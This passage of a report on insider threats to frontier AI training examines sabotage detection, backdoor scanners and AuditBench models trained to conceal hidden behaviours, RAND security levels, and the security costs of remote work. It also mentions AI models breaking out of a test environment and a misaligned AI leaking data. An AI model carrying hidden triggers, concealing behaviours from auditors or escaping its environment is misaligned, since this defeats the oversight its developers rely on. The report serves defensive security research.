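ByteDance's records come from many jobs instead of one large run. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted more than 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. Engineers caused 9,582 of them on purpose, by stopping a job to change its code or data. That is about a hundred a day, so a malicious change would have plenty of company. For the largest jobs, Wan and colleagues also traced three kinds of failure to their causes over one month:

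| Symptom | Caused by hardware or other infrastructure | Caused by engineers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Job stops making progress | 21 | 5 |
| Program tries to use memory it shouldn't | 21 | 41 |
| Calculations produce invalid numbers | 3 | 1 |

The symptom alone is therefore weak evidence of the cause. Wan and colleagues add that when a job fails just after a code change, engineers struggle to tell whether the new code or a machine caused the failure.

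The location of failures is a better clue, because a hardware fault stays with one machine while a malicious edit affects every machine that runs the altered code. Of Meta's 678 interruptions, 37 involved invalid numbers or silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. Investigators traced all 37 to seven servers, although finding the cause took between several hours and several days. If the failures had occurred in one team's jobs on whatever servers ran them, hardware would have been an unlikely explanation.

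A training run can also look normal while silent data corruption changes the model's weights. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. On the faulty machines, the weights gradually drifted from the correct ones, but the loss stayed almost identical. In one later fine-tuning experiment, the loss jumped near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

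A smooth loss curve is poor evidence that nobody has interfered with the weights. Engineers watch the loss because it is easy to measure and reveals many faults, but a small calculation error or a well-made backdoor may barely affect it.

Some of the better defences that researchers have developed against faulty chips could also catch tampering. The method in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) looks for signs of a harmful update and recomputes the latest step when it finds them. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats only the most vulnerable calculations and monitors or adjusts others. This slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on two small models. Ma and colleagues suggest having a spare group of machines repeat a different group's work at each step.

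Such a comparison could expose an attacker who altered the calculations on one server. It would miss a change to the shared training code, because the spare machines would run the altered code too and get the same answer. To catch that, the company would have to run the comparison with a copy of the code from before the change.

### Testing the finished model

If tampering goes unnoticed during training, the company can still look for it in the trained model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most practical backdoor scanner so far, developed at Microsoft. The scanner uses the tendency of models to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

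The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out recurring phrases and tries each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question and become unusually predictable. Finally, the scanner measures whether the best candidates make the model behave worse.

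It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and in five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

The test models had 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the researchers assumed that attackers planted the backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to poisoned pretraining data. The scanner also looks for fixed triggers and needs a way to measure the bad behaviour. A secret loyalty that appeared only in conversations about relevant subjects would be much harder to detect.

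Detection also depends on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues found that detectors with high scores on standard tests did significantly worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more or less intensively than usual. An insider who could experiment on the company's cluster could choose the intensity.

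A partial clue may be enough for an investigator to find a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but a person who saw them would have a good idea of what to try next.

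Finding hidden habits and loyalties takes a broader search. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. They trained the models not to admit to them when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts that used ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many openings for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual conversation format. Tools for examining the model's internal calculations helped in some cases but did not match that result, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

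Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they trained the model on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool exposed it in more than 80% of attempts. When they trained the model on examples of the behaviour and then used their stronger method to stop the model confessing, the tool's advantage largely disappeared. An insider who adds examples to later training would be using something close to the second method, which is harder to detect.

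The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. But every model in the test had a hidden behavior, so AuditBench does not show how often an audit would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

Unlike outsiders, a company can also read the training data. The AI monitor in Lamerton and Roger's experiment found poisoned examples this way. So the company should search the data and the model together, using anything odd in one to decide where to look in the other.

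### What the checks would have shown at ByteDance

If the ByteDance intern did hide code in shared model files and alter his colleagues' training software, as alleged, some of these checks would have been far more useful than others.

| Check | Likely result in such a case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | The team's software rejects a file that no approved person has signed | The intern may have been an approved person |
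| Signed changes to training software | The record shows when the software changed and whose key approved it | Code running on a colleague's account could make changes in the colleague's name |
| Code review | A reader has a good chance of spotting code that stops jobs | Reviewers may not look inside a model file |
| Failure counts | One team's jobs fail unusually often, on machines that work for others | The team may simply have a bug |
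| Repeating a step with the same software | The two results match, or both attempts fail | Both use the altered software |
| Repeating a job with a clean copy of the software and files | The job works, so the cause must be in the team's software or files | Somebody must have kept a clean copy |
| Testing the finished model | Little or nothing | The damage was to experiments, many of which may never have produced a usable model |

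Repeating a failed job with clean software and files would probably have helped most. It takes one job's worth of computing time and doesn't require anybody to suspect a colleague, since an engineer looking for an ordinary bug might try the same thing. The team could have learned within days that the machines were not the cause. The provenance records would then have narrowed the search to changes made since the last working version.

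A saboteur who sat in on the team's meetings, as the intern reportedly did, could switch the interference off during a planned rerun, and the team would conclude that the problem had gone away. The clean copy should therefore be kept where nobody on the affected team can change it, and somebody outside the team should choose which jobs to repeat, without announcing them in advance.

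## What do the proposed security levels require of remote staff?

Unannounced reruns, signed files and limits on outgoing data all cost money and slow people down, so a company has to decide how much protection is enough. That depends on which attackers it expects, because measures that stop an amateur may do nothing against an intelligence service. The best-known attempt to match defences to attackers is in two RAND studies, one on model weights (2024) and one on algorithmic insights (2026).

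### From attackers to levels

RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time and money. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to seizing a data centre with soldiers, and asked experts to rate how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings assumed that the target was an average technology company with basic security. A defence against a method belongs at the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals and its own staff could leave out the defences against those eight.

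The result was five weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method for insights and added six methods of attack, such as looking over someone's shoulder, that matter because people can overhear, see or remember an idea. They set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. An insight level also assumes suitable protection for the weights, but a company can aim higher for one than for the other, for example WSL4 with ISL2.

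| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules for weights (2024) | Main rules for insights (2026) | Working from home on protected insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, $1,000 | Staff keep weights on company systems | Monitoring software on laptops; confidentiality agreements | Allowed |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers; remote access through a VPN | Managed devices; sharing only with those who need to know | Allowed |
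| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders | Nobody can freely copy the weights; few people have close access | No personal devices; formal compartments | Not forbidden, but hard to reconcile with some rules |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Separate storage with limits built into the hardware | Remote access only from approved offices | Forbidden |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | Isolated network; supervised access | No remote work; cleared staff | Forbidden |

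Both studies describe what a company would probably need to stop a given attacker. They don't cover which attackers it should worry about, and neither is meant as a formal standard.

### What the weight levels allow

At WSL1, the company trusts staff to keep sensitive files on its own devices and cloud accounts. The first big change for remote workers comes at WSL2, where weights may exist only on servers, not on laptops. Staff can still reach those servers from home using a VPN and a hardware key. RAND suggests asking for the key again if about a minute has passed since the last check. The company also forbids personal use of work computers, shared passwords and unprotected Wi-Fi. Staff can follow all these rules at home, but WSL2 is not designed to stop insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks that remain at that level.

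WSL3 is meant to stop them. Even authorised staff can no longer open the weights as an ordinary file, and they have three ways to work with them instead:

- They can use a program that the security team has checked, which might accept text and return the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like on a protected server, but the server limits how much data comes back.
- They can work freely on a computer with no network connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

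The first two kinds of access are possible from home, but the third isn't. RAND suggests limiting the second kind to 100 people, the third to 50, and the ability to make copies to 20.

For the protected server, RAND gives the example of a monthly allowance of one gigabyte per researcher. One dishonest researcher using the whole allowance would need almost 42 years to steal the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, rounded down to 500 gigabytes. Fifty researchers working together would need ten months. The allowance is a good defence against a lone thief, wherever they work, but a company would also need a limit on the combined total, which RAND proposes setting at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.

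At WSL4, hardware limits the total amount of data that can leave the protected system, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. Staff can't bring their own devices near the machines, and the company occasionally tests employees' integrity. At WSL5, all copies of the weights except those serving customers are on a network with no connection to the outside world. Anyone who needs direct access to those copies has to go where they are kept, and everyone who enters is supervised. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach WSL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

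### What the insight levels allow

The rules for insights affect many more people, because researchers handle insights whenever they read code or discuss an experiment. ISL1 requires little of them beyond a confidentiality agreement and monitoring software on their laptops. At ISL2 the company manages every phone, tablet and laptop that accesses sensitive research, bans sending the research through personal email or unmanaged messaging apps, and has a formal process for people who leave.

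ISL3 forbids personal devices for AI research. In their detailed benchmarks, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define this ban to cover personally owned computers "even when VPN or remote desktop access is technically possible". A contractor who views a locked-down remote desktop on their own computer would break this rule, although the files never leave the company's server. The company would have to send every such contractor a laptop.

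Employees can still work from home at ISL3, but some of the other rules are written for workspaces the employer controls. Security staff randomly check workspaces. Employees have to lock away printed notes, and nobody outside should be able to read a screen through a window. To apply these rules to home workers, an employer would have to inspect their homes.

Under ISL4, staff can no longer work on protected insights from home. The study's summary table allows remote work from "approved fixed locations", but the full definition limits these to a small set of approved offices that meet physical and monitoring requirements. It also rules out working while travelling or at shared desks. A researcher in London could still connect to a system in California if both the office and the connection were approved. Managers also review foreign travel in advance, and guards may search people as they leave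 secure areas.

At ISL5, nobody may work remotely on protected insights or on systems that can administer them, and staff may not talk about them outside approved areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that people "might be required to live onsite or adjacent" to the facility. Only people cleared under one country's system have access, and the insights are not routinely shared with foreign staff. SpaceXSI's London teams, which build infrastructure for a training cluster in Tennessee, would lose access to any insight that the company protected at this level under the American system, even if they came to a guarded office every day.

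These restrictions apply to the insights a company chooses to protect at each level. A company could protect one training method at ISL4 and let the same researchers do less sensitive work from home.

### One request at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

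Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. At ISL1, the chat is encrypted and logged, but she can read everything in the other team's repository. At ISL2, she can't open the repository, so her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary.

At ISL3, each team's work has a code name and its own confidentiality agreement. When Chen asks about another team's recipe, someone cleared for it writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams. ISL4 adds approval by two people, separate encryption keys and a hidden mark that would identify Chen's copy if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, and two people carry the answer on a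 storage device to a handover point.

Chen gets what she needs at every level from ISL2 onwards, and up to ISL3 she could receive it at home. Most of the reduction in what an attacker could steal from her comes at ISL2, when she no longer has the recipe. That step requires a manager who can judge what she needs, but no special technology.

Linwei Ding's thefts from Google also suggest that ISL3 matters more than the location rules at higher levels. ISL3 measures include blocks on copying into unmanaged applications and on transferring labelled files to unmanaged cloud storage, and Ding had to do both. If the measures had worked properly, they should have stopped him in the first summer of the thefts, when he was living in California. The ISL4 rule on approved offices would have made a difference mainly when he was in China.

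### The employee and the planted agent

RAND puts insiders in OC3, alongside crime syndicates. Its example is a senior member of the research team, who has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but much better access. A planted agent trained and supported by a state's intelligence service belongs with that service, in OC4 or OC5.

This distinction is hard for an employer to apply, because an employee who acts alone and one who works for a foreign government can have the same job and permissions. A company that adopts ISL3 because "insiders are OC3" has prepared for the employee who acts alone. It may also catch the one who works for a foreign government, since both would leave the same logs, but ISL3 isn't designed to guarantee that.

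The checks on staff become stricter at each level. At WSL3, RAND recommends background checks for everyone and extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems. ISL4 also requires staff to report relationships that could expose someone to pressure, and adds a surveillance programme that combines building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Much of this would be hard to justify under data-protection law in parts of Europe.

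Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't expect ISL4 to find a planted agent reliably, so they rely on compartments to limit what the agent can reach. They consider the security clearances at ISL5 a more direct defence, but call even those imperfect. Some clearance holders, for example, helped the North Korean job scheme.

In the United States, only the government can grant security clearances, and it normally grants them to people who need classified information for a government job or contract. Most AI research is not classified. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow equivalent vetting, but a company on its own can't search intelligence files or question a candidate's contacts abroad with a government's authority. A company seeking ISL5 would therefore need the government's cooperation before it could decide who was allowed to do the work.

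Companies can more easily hire people who know how intelligence services operate. At WSL3, RAND calls for at least one member of the security team to have hands-on experience carrying out or defending against attacks by capable states, and at WSL4 it calls for more such experience. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council, announced in August 2025, included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Board members and advisers can press a company to take spies seriously, but they don't monitor security alerts, so these appointments are little evidence of either company's security level.

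The attacker scale has no separate level for AI agents. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues analysed the notes from their expert workshop, they used a label for a misaligned AI that leaks data. Their final list of 44 attack methods has no separate entry for this, and the closest is a coding assistant that reveals restricted code to the wrong employee. That looks like a significant gap, given that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the month the study appeared.

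### How good is the evidence?

The levels are based on expert judgement. For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Only two interviewees specialized in insider threats, although the experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk.

The evidence for the 2026 study is thinner. Twenty experts took part in the workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten by filling in worksheets separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and reviewed published cases. Three of the 20 participants had expertise in the recruitment and manipulation of people, which the group rated as the most worrying threat. One participant was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the workshop included few of the people best placed to say how researchers would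 react to the rules or find ways round them.

The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each attack was feasible and whether a company could counter it. The researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale and looked for levels where the defences seemed too weak or too strong. With so few experts, one changed answer could noticeably move a score. Readers can't easily check this, because the appendix the study cites for the full scores is about compartments.

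The recommendations may still be reasonable, since many of the measures come from government standards and the researchers asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to comment on a draft. But nobody has compared the number of leaks at AI companies at ISL3 and ISL4, so the claim that a company needs to end home working to stop a leading intelligence service is an informed guess. Experts in both studies agreed fairly well about levels 1 and 2 but much less about the top levels, whose costs are also disputed. In 2024 some thought WSL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

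### What the AI companies promise

The AI companies' frameworks borrow from RAND's scale or resemble it, but they differ in how they treat insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has a similar name to RAND's level 3 but belongs to a separate scale. In May 2025, days before first applying the standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed which insiders the standard had to stop. A "basic" insider became someone with no access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, counted as "sophisticated" and fell outside the standard.

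Anthropic's standard left out the employees who could most easily steal the weights. RAND's WSL3, by contrast, is designed to address theft by a senior researcher. Anthropic did apply some controls to people with access, including approval by a second person, so its practice was better than the standard's definition suggests.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly equal to RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. They recommended level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, so a model could cross the cyberattack or weapons thresholds without the framework recommending protection against the company's own staff. The recommendation is a minimum, though, and Google's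 ordinary security already included some insider controls when Ding worked there.

The controls listed in OpenAI's governance framework would fit mostly at WSL3. An outsider can check a list of controls more easily than a promise to stop a type of attacker, but the list is less informative because an item such as staff screening can mean anything from a call to a former employer to a full investigation.

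The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is drafting a standard for the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights. This is somewhat easier than protecting insights at the same level, ISL5, because engineers can work far from an isolated data centre if the few connections into it are narrow enough. That arrangement would not meet ISL5, because the engineers know the secrets themselves. A data centre built to the task force's standard could protect a model's weights from a leading state while the method for training the next model leaked from someone's home.

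### The levels and sabotage

RAND designed both sets of levels to prevent theft. The 2024 study leaves out training data poisoning because a thief is unlikely to need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include poisoning only as a way to make a model leak secrets later, and discuss integrity only where it overlaps with secrecy. A company could therefore reach a high security level and still be easy to sabotage.

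The table sorts some of the main measures by what they would do against each danger. The judgements in its last two columns are rough.

| Measure | Level | Against theft | Against sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | WSL3 and WSL4 | Strong for weights, weak for insights | None |
| Two people approve changes to sensitive code | WSL3 | Protects the other controls | Strong, for the code it covers |
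| Regular comparison with a clean copy of security software | WSL3 | Protects the other controls | Useful if extended to training software |
| Checked and fixed versions of outside software | ISL3 | Blocks some break-ins | Blocks some poisoned packages |
| No personal devices | ISL3 | Strong | Slight; makes a stolen account harder to use |
| Builds that others can reproduce exactly | ISL4 | Slight | Reveals a program that doesn't match its source code |
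| Logs that nobody can overwrite | ISL4 | Helps investigators | Helps investigators |
| Compulsory holidays and job rotation | ISL4 | Some | A stand-in may notice something odd |
| Work only from approved offices | ISL4 | Strong against onlookers and thieves at home | Slight |
| Security clearances | ISL5 | Some, against planted agents | Some, against planted agents |

Nearly all the measures that most affect remote staff are meant to protect secrecy. For example, the protected server that RAND describes at WSL3 limits only the connection that returns results. It does not limit the connection through which staff upload code and data, which is the one a saboteur would use.

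Two-person approval looks more promising but may not cover enough. RAND applies it to code that can reach the weights and to code or settings that affect the system's security. That probably includes the central training program but not a data filter or a scoring rule, neither of which needs access to the weights. Adding those files to the rule would be simple, but reviewing changes to them would take time. RAND also suggests comparing security software with a protected clean copy, and notes that a company could extend this check to the integrity of the whole system.

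Compulsory holidays are the cheapest of the ISL4 measures that help with both dangers. Banks have long used them because some frauds need the fraudster's daily attention. If the ByteDance intern adjusted his code after each meeting about the failures, as his colleagues alleged, two weeks without access might have ended the interference and helped the team find its source. A holiday would do little against a saboteur who had poisoned a dataset months earlier, because that sabotage would not depend on continued access.

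One ISL4 measure could harm integrity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting training recipes or settings that are each altered slightly differently, so that investigators can trace a leaked version to the person who leaked it. But an honest engineer might train a model with an altered recipe, and anyone investigating a strange setting in a failed run would first have to ask the security team whether it had planted it. A company that uses this measure should keep the altered versions out of any file that a training job can read.

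### Where the companies stand

No AI company has published an independent assessment against every measure in RAND's levels, so estimates of their current levels are rough. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, put its fictional leading American company at about level 2 in early 2026, working towards level 3 and still far from protection against states. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that many developers had probably adopted the measures in ISL1 and ISL2. They compared ISL3 to the practices of security-conscious defence contractors, and thought that companies wanting ISL4 or ISL5 would probably need to work with the government. They also recommended starting early on secure buildings and staff vetting, which can take years to prepare.

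Some public evidence suggests that AI companies did not consistently meet even level 2. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, which WSL2 forbids. If Reuters' sources were right about OpenAI's shared repository, the company also fell short of ISL2's need-to-know requirement, at least for the material in that repository.

The same companies also have controls from higher levels. OpenAI gives staff temporary permissions for sensitive resources, which is an ISL3 measure, and Anthropic limits outgoing data, which appears at WSL3 and WSL4. A single level for a whole company would hide these differences. An attacker needs only one gap, and RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a weakness in another. For remote staff, it would be more useful to know which insights a company protects at each level, and which of those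 insights staff can open at home.

Outside auditors may soon be able to ask companies what security they require of remote staff. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. On 3 December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone decides what the auditors should measure.

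RAND's levels would be a convenient basis for those standards, since companies already refer to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using them as a checklist, and the risk of sabotage is a good reason to heed that warning. An auditor who followed the levels closely would find out whether staff can take the weights home, but not whether they could secretly change what the next model is taught. To find that out, the auditor would have to ask who can edit the data filters and scoring rules, and who checks those edits.

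## What would bringing the work on site gain and cost?

An AI company could require everyone working on frontier training to work from its own offices. That would be stricter than most attendance rules the companies publish, and close to what RAND's top two levels require for protected insights. The cluster would usually still be far away, so "on site" here means a building where the employer controls the doors, the computers and the network.

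### The case for a controlled office

In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US government agencies, interviewed insiders at leading AI labs and was alarmed by what it heard. The Washington Times (2024) quoted its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, on staff "taking their laptops out down the street to the nearest Starbucks" to work. In a café, a stranger can read a screen, film someone typing a password or grab an unlocked laptop. Gladstone would not name the labs, which may have tightened their rules since then. The State Department, which had worked with Gladstone on the inquiry, said the assessment didn't represent the government's views.

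Working from home is safer than working from a café, but an employer can enforce a ban on phones only in a controlled room. Such a ban is the most direct defence against an employee who photographs a screen, which even a locked-down remote desktop can't prevent.

It is also hard to hold a job under someone else's name, or to work through a laptop farm, when colleagues expect to see you in person every day. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that remote staff lose an informal check on forged messages, which is to ask the supposed sender whether they wrote them.

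These advantages mostly protect secrecy, but one piece of evidence suggests that offices might also help against sabotage. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright, 2024) cites a study by Emanuel and co-authors, which found that software engineers received more feedback when they worked near their colleagues. People who comment on more of each other's work have more chances to spot a harmful line of code. However, the engineers, especially the senior ones, also wrote less code, and the finding concerns ordinary feedback, not the detection of sabotage.

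Advocates of less remote work often want less contracting too, because they think people who have little contact with an organisation are more likely to act against its interests. Contractors are also the largest gap in AI companies' attendance rules. That gap would be difficult to close, because the doctors and lawyers who write training tasks and grade models' answers through firms such as Mercor mostly have other careers, and few would move to San Francisco for the work.

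### What a guarded building doesn't stop

Some of the most damaging spies in American history went to work every day in guarded buildings. Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for nine years while working for the CIA, and Robert Hanssen did the same at the FBI, on and off, for more than twenty. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in 2001. She mostly memorised documents at her desk and typed them up at home, so a bag search would have found nothing.

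Almost everyone with access to such secrets worked on site, so these cases can't show that offices make spying more likely. But they show that guards, clearances and daily contact with colleagues can all fail for years. One of Ames's colleagues did report his unexplained spending in 1989, but the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994.

An office also gathers valuable conversations in one place, which is presumably why someone hid a recorder in an OpenAI conference room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers responded by calling for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Those controls matter whether employees work on site or remotely.

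Bringing the work on site would also make it depend on the office's security guards. If Anthropic had allowed frontier work only inside its San Francisco offices, a guards' strike, which was possible in August 2026, would have forced it to stop the work or find other guards at short notice.

Strict rules can also hinder safety research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, reports that around the start of October 2026 OpenAI let go two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside group that tests AI models. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, describes all three as safety researchers and says the case raises questions about independent testing. The dispute was over what the staff told outsiders, not where they worked. But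 outside testers sometimes need to talk to the people who built a model, and confining those people to closed rooms would make that harder.

### A trial at Trip.com

The best evidence on how attendance rules affect staff comes from Trip.com, a Chinese travel company with about 35,000 employees. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) analyses a six-month trial there that began in August 2021 and covered 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff. Employees born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others had to come in all five days.

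During the trial, 7.2% of the office group (about 59 people) left the company, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group (about 38). The hybrid group's rate was a third lower, but the difference was only about 21 people. If home days made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Hybrid work did not noticeably harm performance. Bloom and colleagues could rule out an average difference of half a grade in performance reviews over the next two years, and a 10% difference in the lines of code that the company's 653 engineers submitted. Lines of code are a crude measure, particularly for research, where a week's work may end in a ten-line change.

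The gain in retention came from non-managers. Managers left at about the same rate in both groups, roughly 3%, but the trial included only 395 of them, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. Trip.com designed and ran the trial, and one of the three authors works there. But the company had reason to want an accurate answer, since it estimated that each departure cost about $20,000. After the trial, it offered hybrid work to all its staff.

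### Who leaves when the office becomes compulsory

Taking away a freedom people already have may affect them differently from granting a new one. Van Dijcke and colleagues studied what happened after Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX ordered staff back to the office in 2022. Using a database of CVs, they built a "synthetic Microsoft", a weighted mix of similar companies that had issued no such order. They chose the weights so that staff in the mix closely matched Microsoft's in length of service before the order. They built a second mix to match job titles, then compared Microsoft with both mixes in the quarter after the order.

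People who left Microsoft had served an average of 111 days longer than expected, and the share with senior titles was about 8 percentage points higher. As a result, about 1.7% of the workforce shifted towards junior titles. The shift was up to 2% at Apple, which required one office day a week, and up to 5% at SpaceX, which required full attendance. SpaceX is the company most closely connected to a frontier lab, since it now owns xAI, but its estimate is based on the smallest sample, about 2,800 CVs.

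Microsoft and Apple disputed the first version of the study, as Fortune (2024) reported. An economics journal has since accepted a revised version, dated September 2026. The revision still covers only the first quarter after each order.

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain*, which followed the online profiles of more than three million workers at 54 large American technology and finance companies. After the companies announced return-to-office orders, staff turnover rose by 13–14%, and managers and highly skilled people were more likely to leave than their colleagues. The average time to fill a vacancy rose from 51 days to 63.

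The two studies don't necessarily conflict on total departures. Van Dijcke and colleagues found no clear change in how many people left Microsoft, but their method could only rule out changes larger than about 1.5 percentage points a month. Microsoft was losing around 1.6% of its staff each month, so a 14% rise would have added 0.2 points, far too little to detect.

Turnover rose nearly three times as much for women as for men in the larger study, but Van Dijcke and colleagues found no such difference at Microsoft. The Trip.com trial is closer to the larger study, because working some days from home cut women's departure rate from 9.2% to 4.2% and made no clear difference to men's.

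### Would AI researchers leave too?

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers, 10% of whom leave each year, and a full-attendance rule increases departures by 14%, from 100 to 114 a year. Replacing the additional 14 people would cost little compared with a training run, but each would also leave with years of research knowledge. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that people leaving Microsoft became more likely to join other large companies, some of them direct competitors. An attendance rule meant to protect algorithmic insights could therefore cause some of those insights to reach a rival legally.

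Whether AI researchers would leave at the same rate depends on their alternatives. When Van Dijcke and colleagues repeated their analysis for Amazon and Google, which ordered staff back to the office in 2023 during a wave of layoffs, the effect seemed to disappear. They warn that the layoffs make this result unreliable, but people plausibly put up with more when jobs are scarce. Leading AI researchers today probably have more choice than most engineers had in 2022. But the best-known frontier labs also expect most of their staff in the office, so a researcher who wants to stay at the frontier and work entirely from home has few employers to choose from.

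AI companies could also pay people to accept the rule. An experiment that Van Dijcke and colleagues cite found that workers would give up about 8% of their pay, on average, for a hybrid schedule. A frontier lab could easily add that to its salaries. But some people valued working from home much more than average, and money might not keep a researcher whose family lives in another city.

The Trip.com trial applies best to companies like OpenAI, which advertises three office days a week, the same as the trial's hybrid schedule. Bloom and colleagues are unsure whether their results extend to people who come in one day a week or less, which is closer to the arrangement for Anthropic's more distant staff. Neither the trial nor the studies of return-to-office orders measured leaks or sabotage, so their figures cover the drawbacks of on-site work but not any security benefit.

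### The experts' dispute

RAND's experts disagreed about whether the gain from physical security is worth the cost, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their views differed by professional background. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and rooms shielded against radio leaks were necessary or good value, while most of those from the intelligence world thought such measures were essential to defend against states.

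The recorder at OpenAI, which became public seventeen months after RAND's workshop, shows that the intelligence specialists were right to worry about the security of rooms. It is weaker support for their remedies, because radio shielding doesn't stop a device that stores sound on a memory card, and a camera or a regular search of the room costs far less.

Measures that would slow research or harm a company's culture were highly controversial too. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would have significant downsides, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the disruption at a particular company. The answer depends on how much the company's insights are worth and who is trying to steal them, so more research on attendance rules won't settle it.

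Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks competition has already decided how AI leaders weigh speed against security. He wrote that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even against America's greatest adversaries, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, no company will slow its researchers for a security benefit it can't measure while its rivals carry on as before.

OpenAI's conduct since he left in April 2026 suggests that he overstates the point. The company has paused training and accepted large delays for security, although only after its models had broken out of their test environment. A rule that bound every frontier lab would also weaken his objection, because no company would fall behind by obeying it and fewer researchers would resign if rivals had the same rule.

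### Middle courses

Companies have already begun to restrict access to parts of their offices. According to the Financial Times, whose reporting Constantin summarises, OpenAI walls off some areas with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Futurism reports that OpenAI also limits where staff may discuss sensitive work. These measures keep colleagues out of certain rooms, but they don't limit what the people allowed in can access from home.

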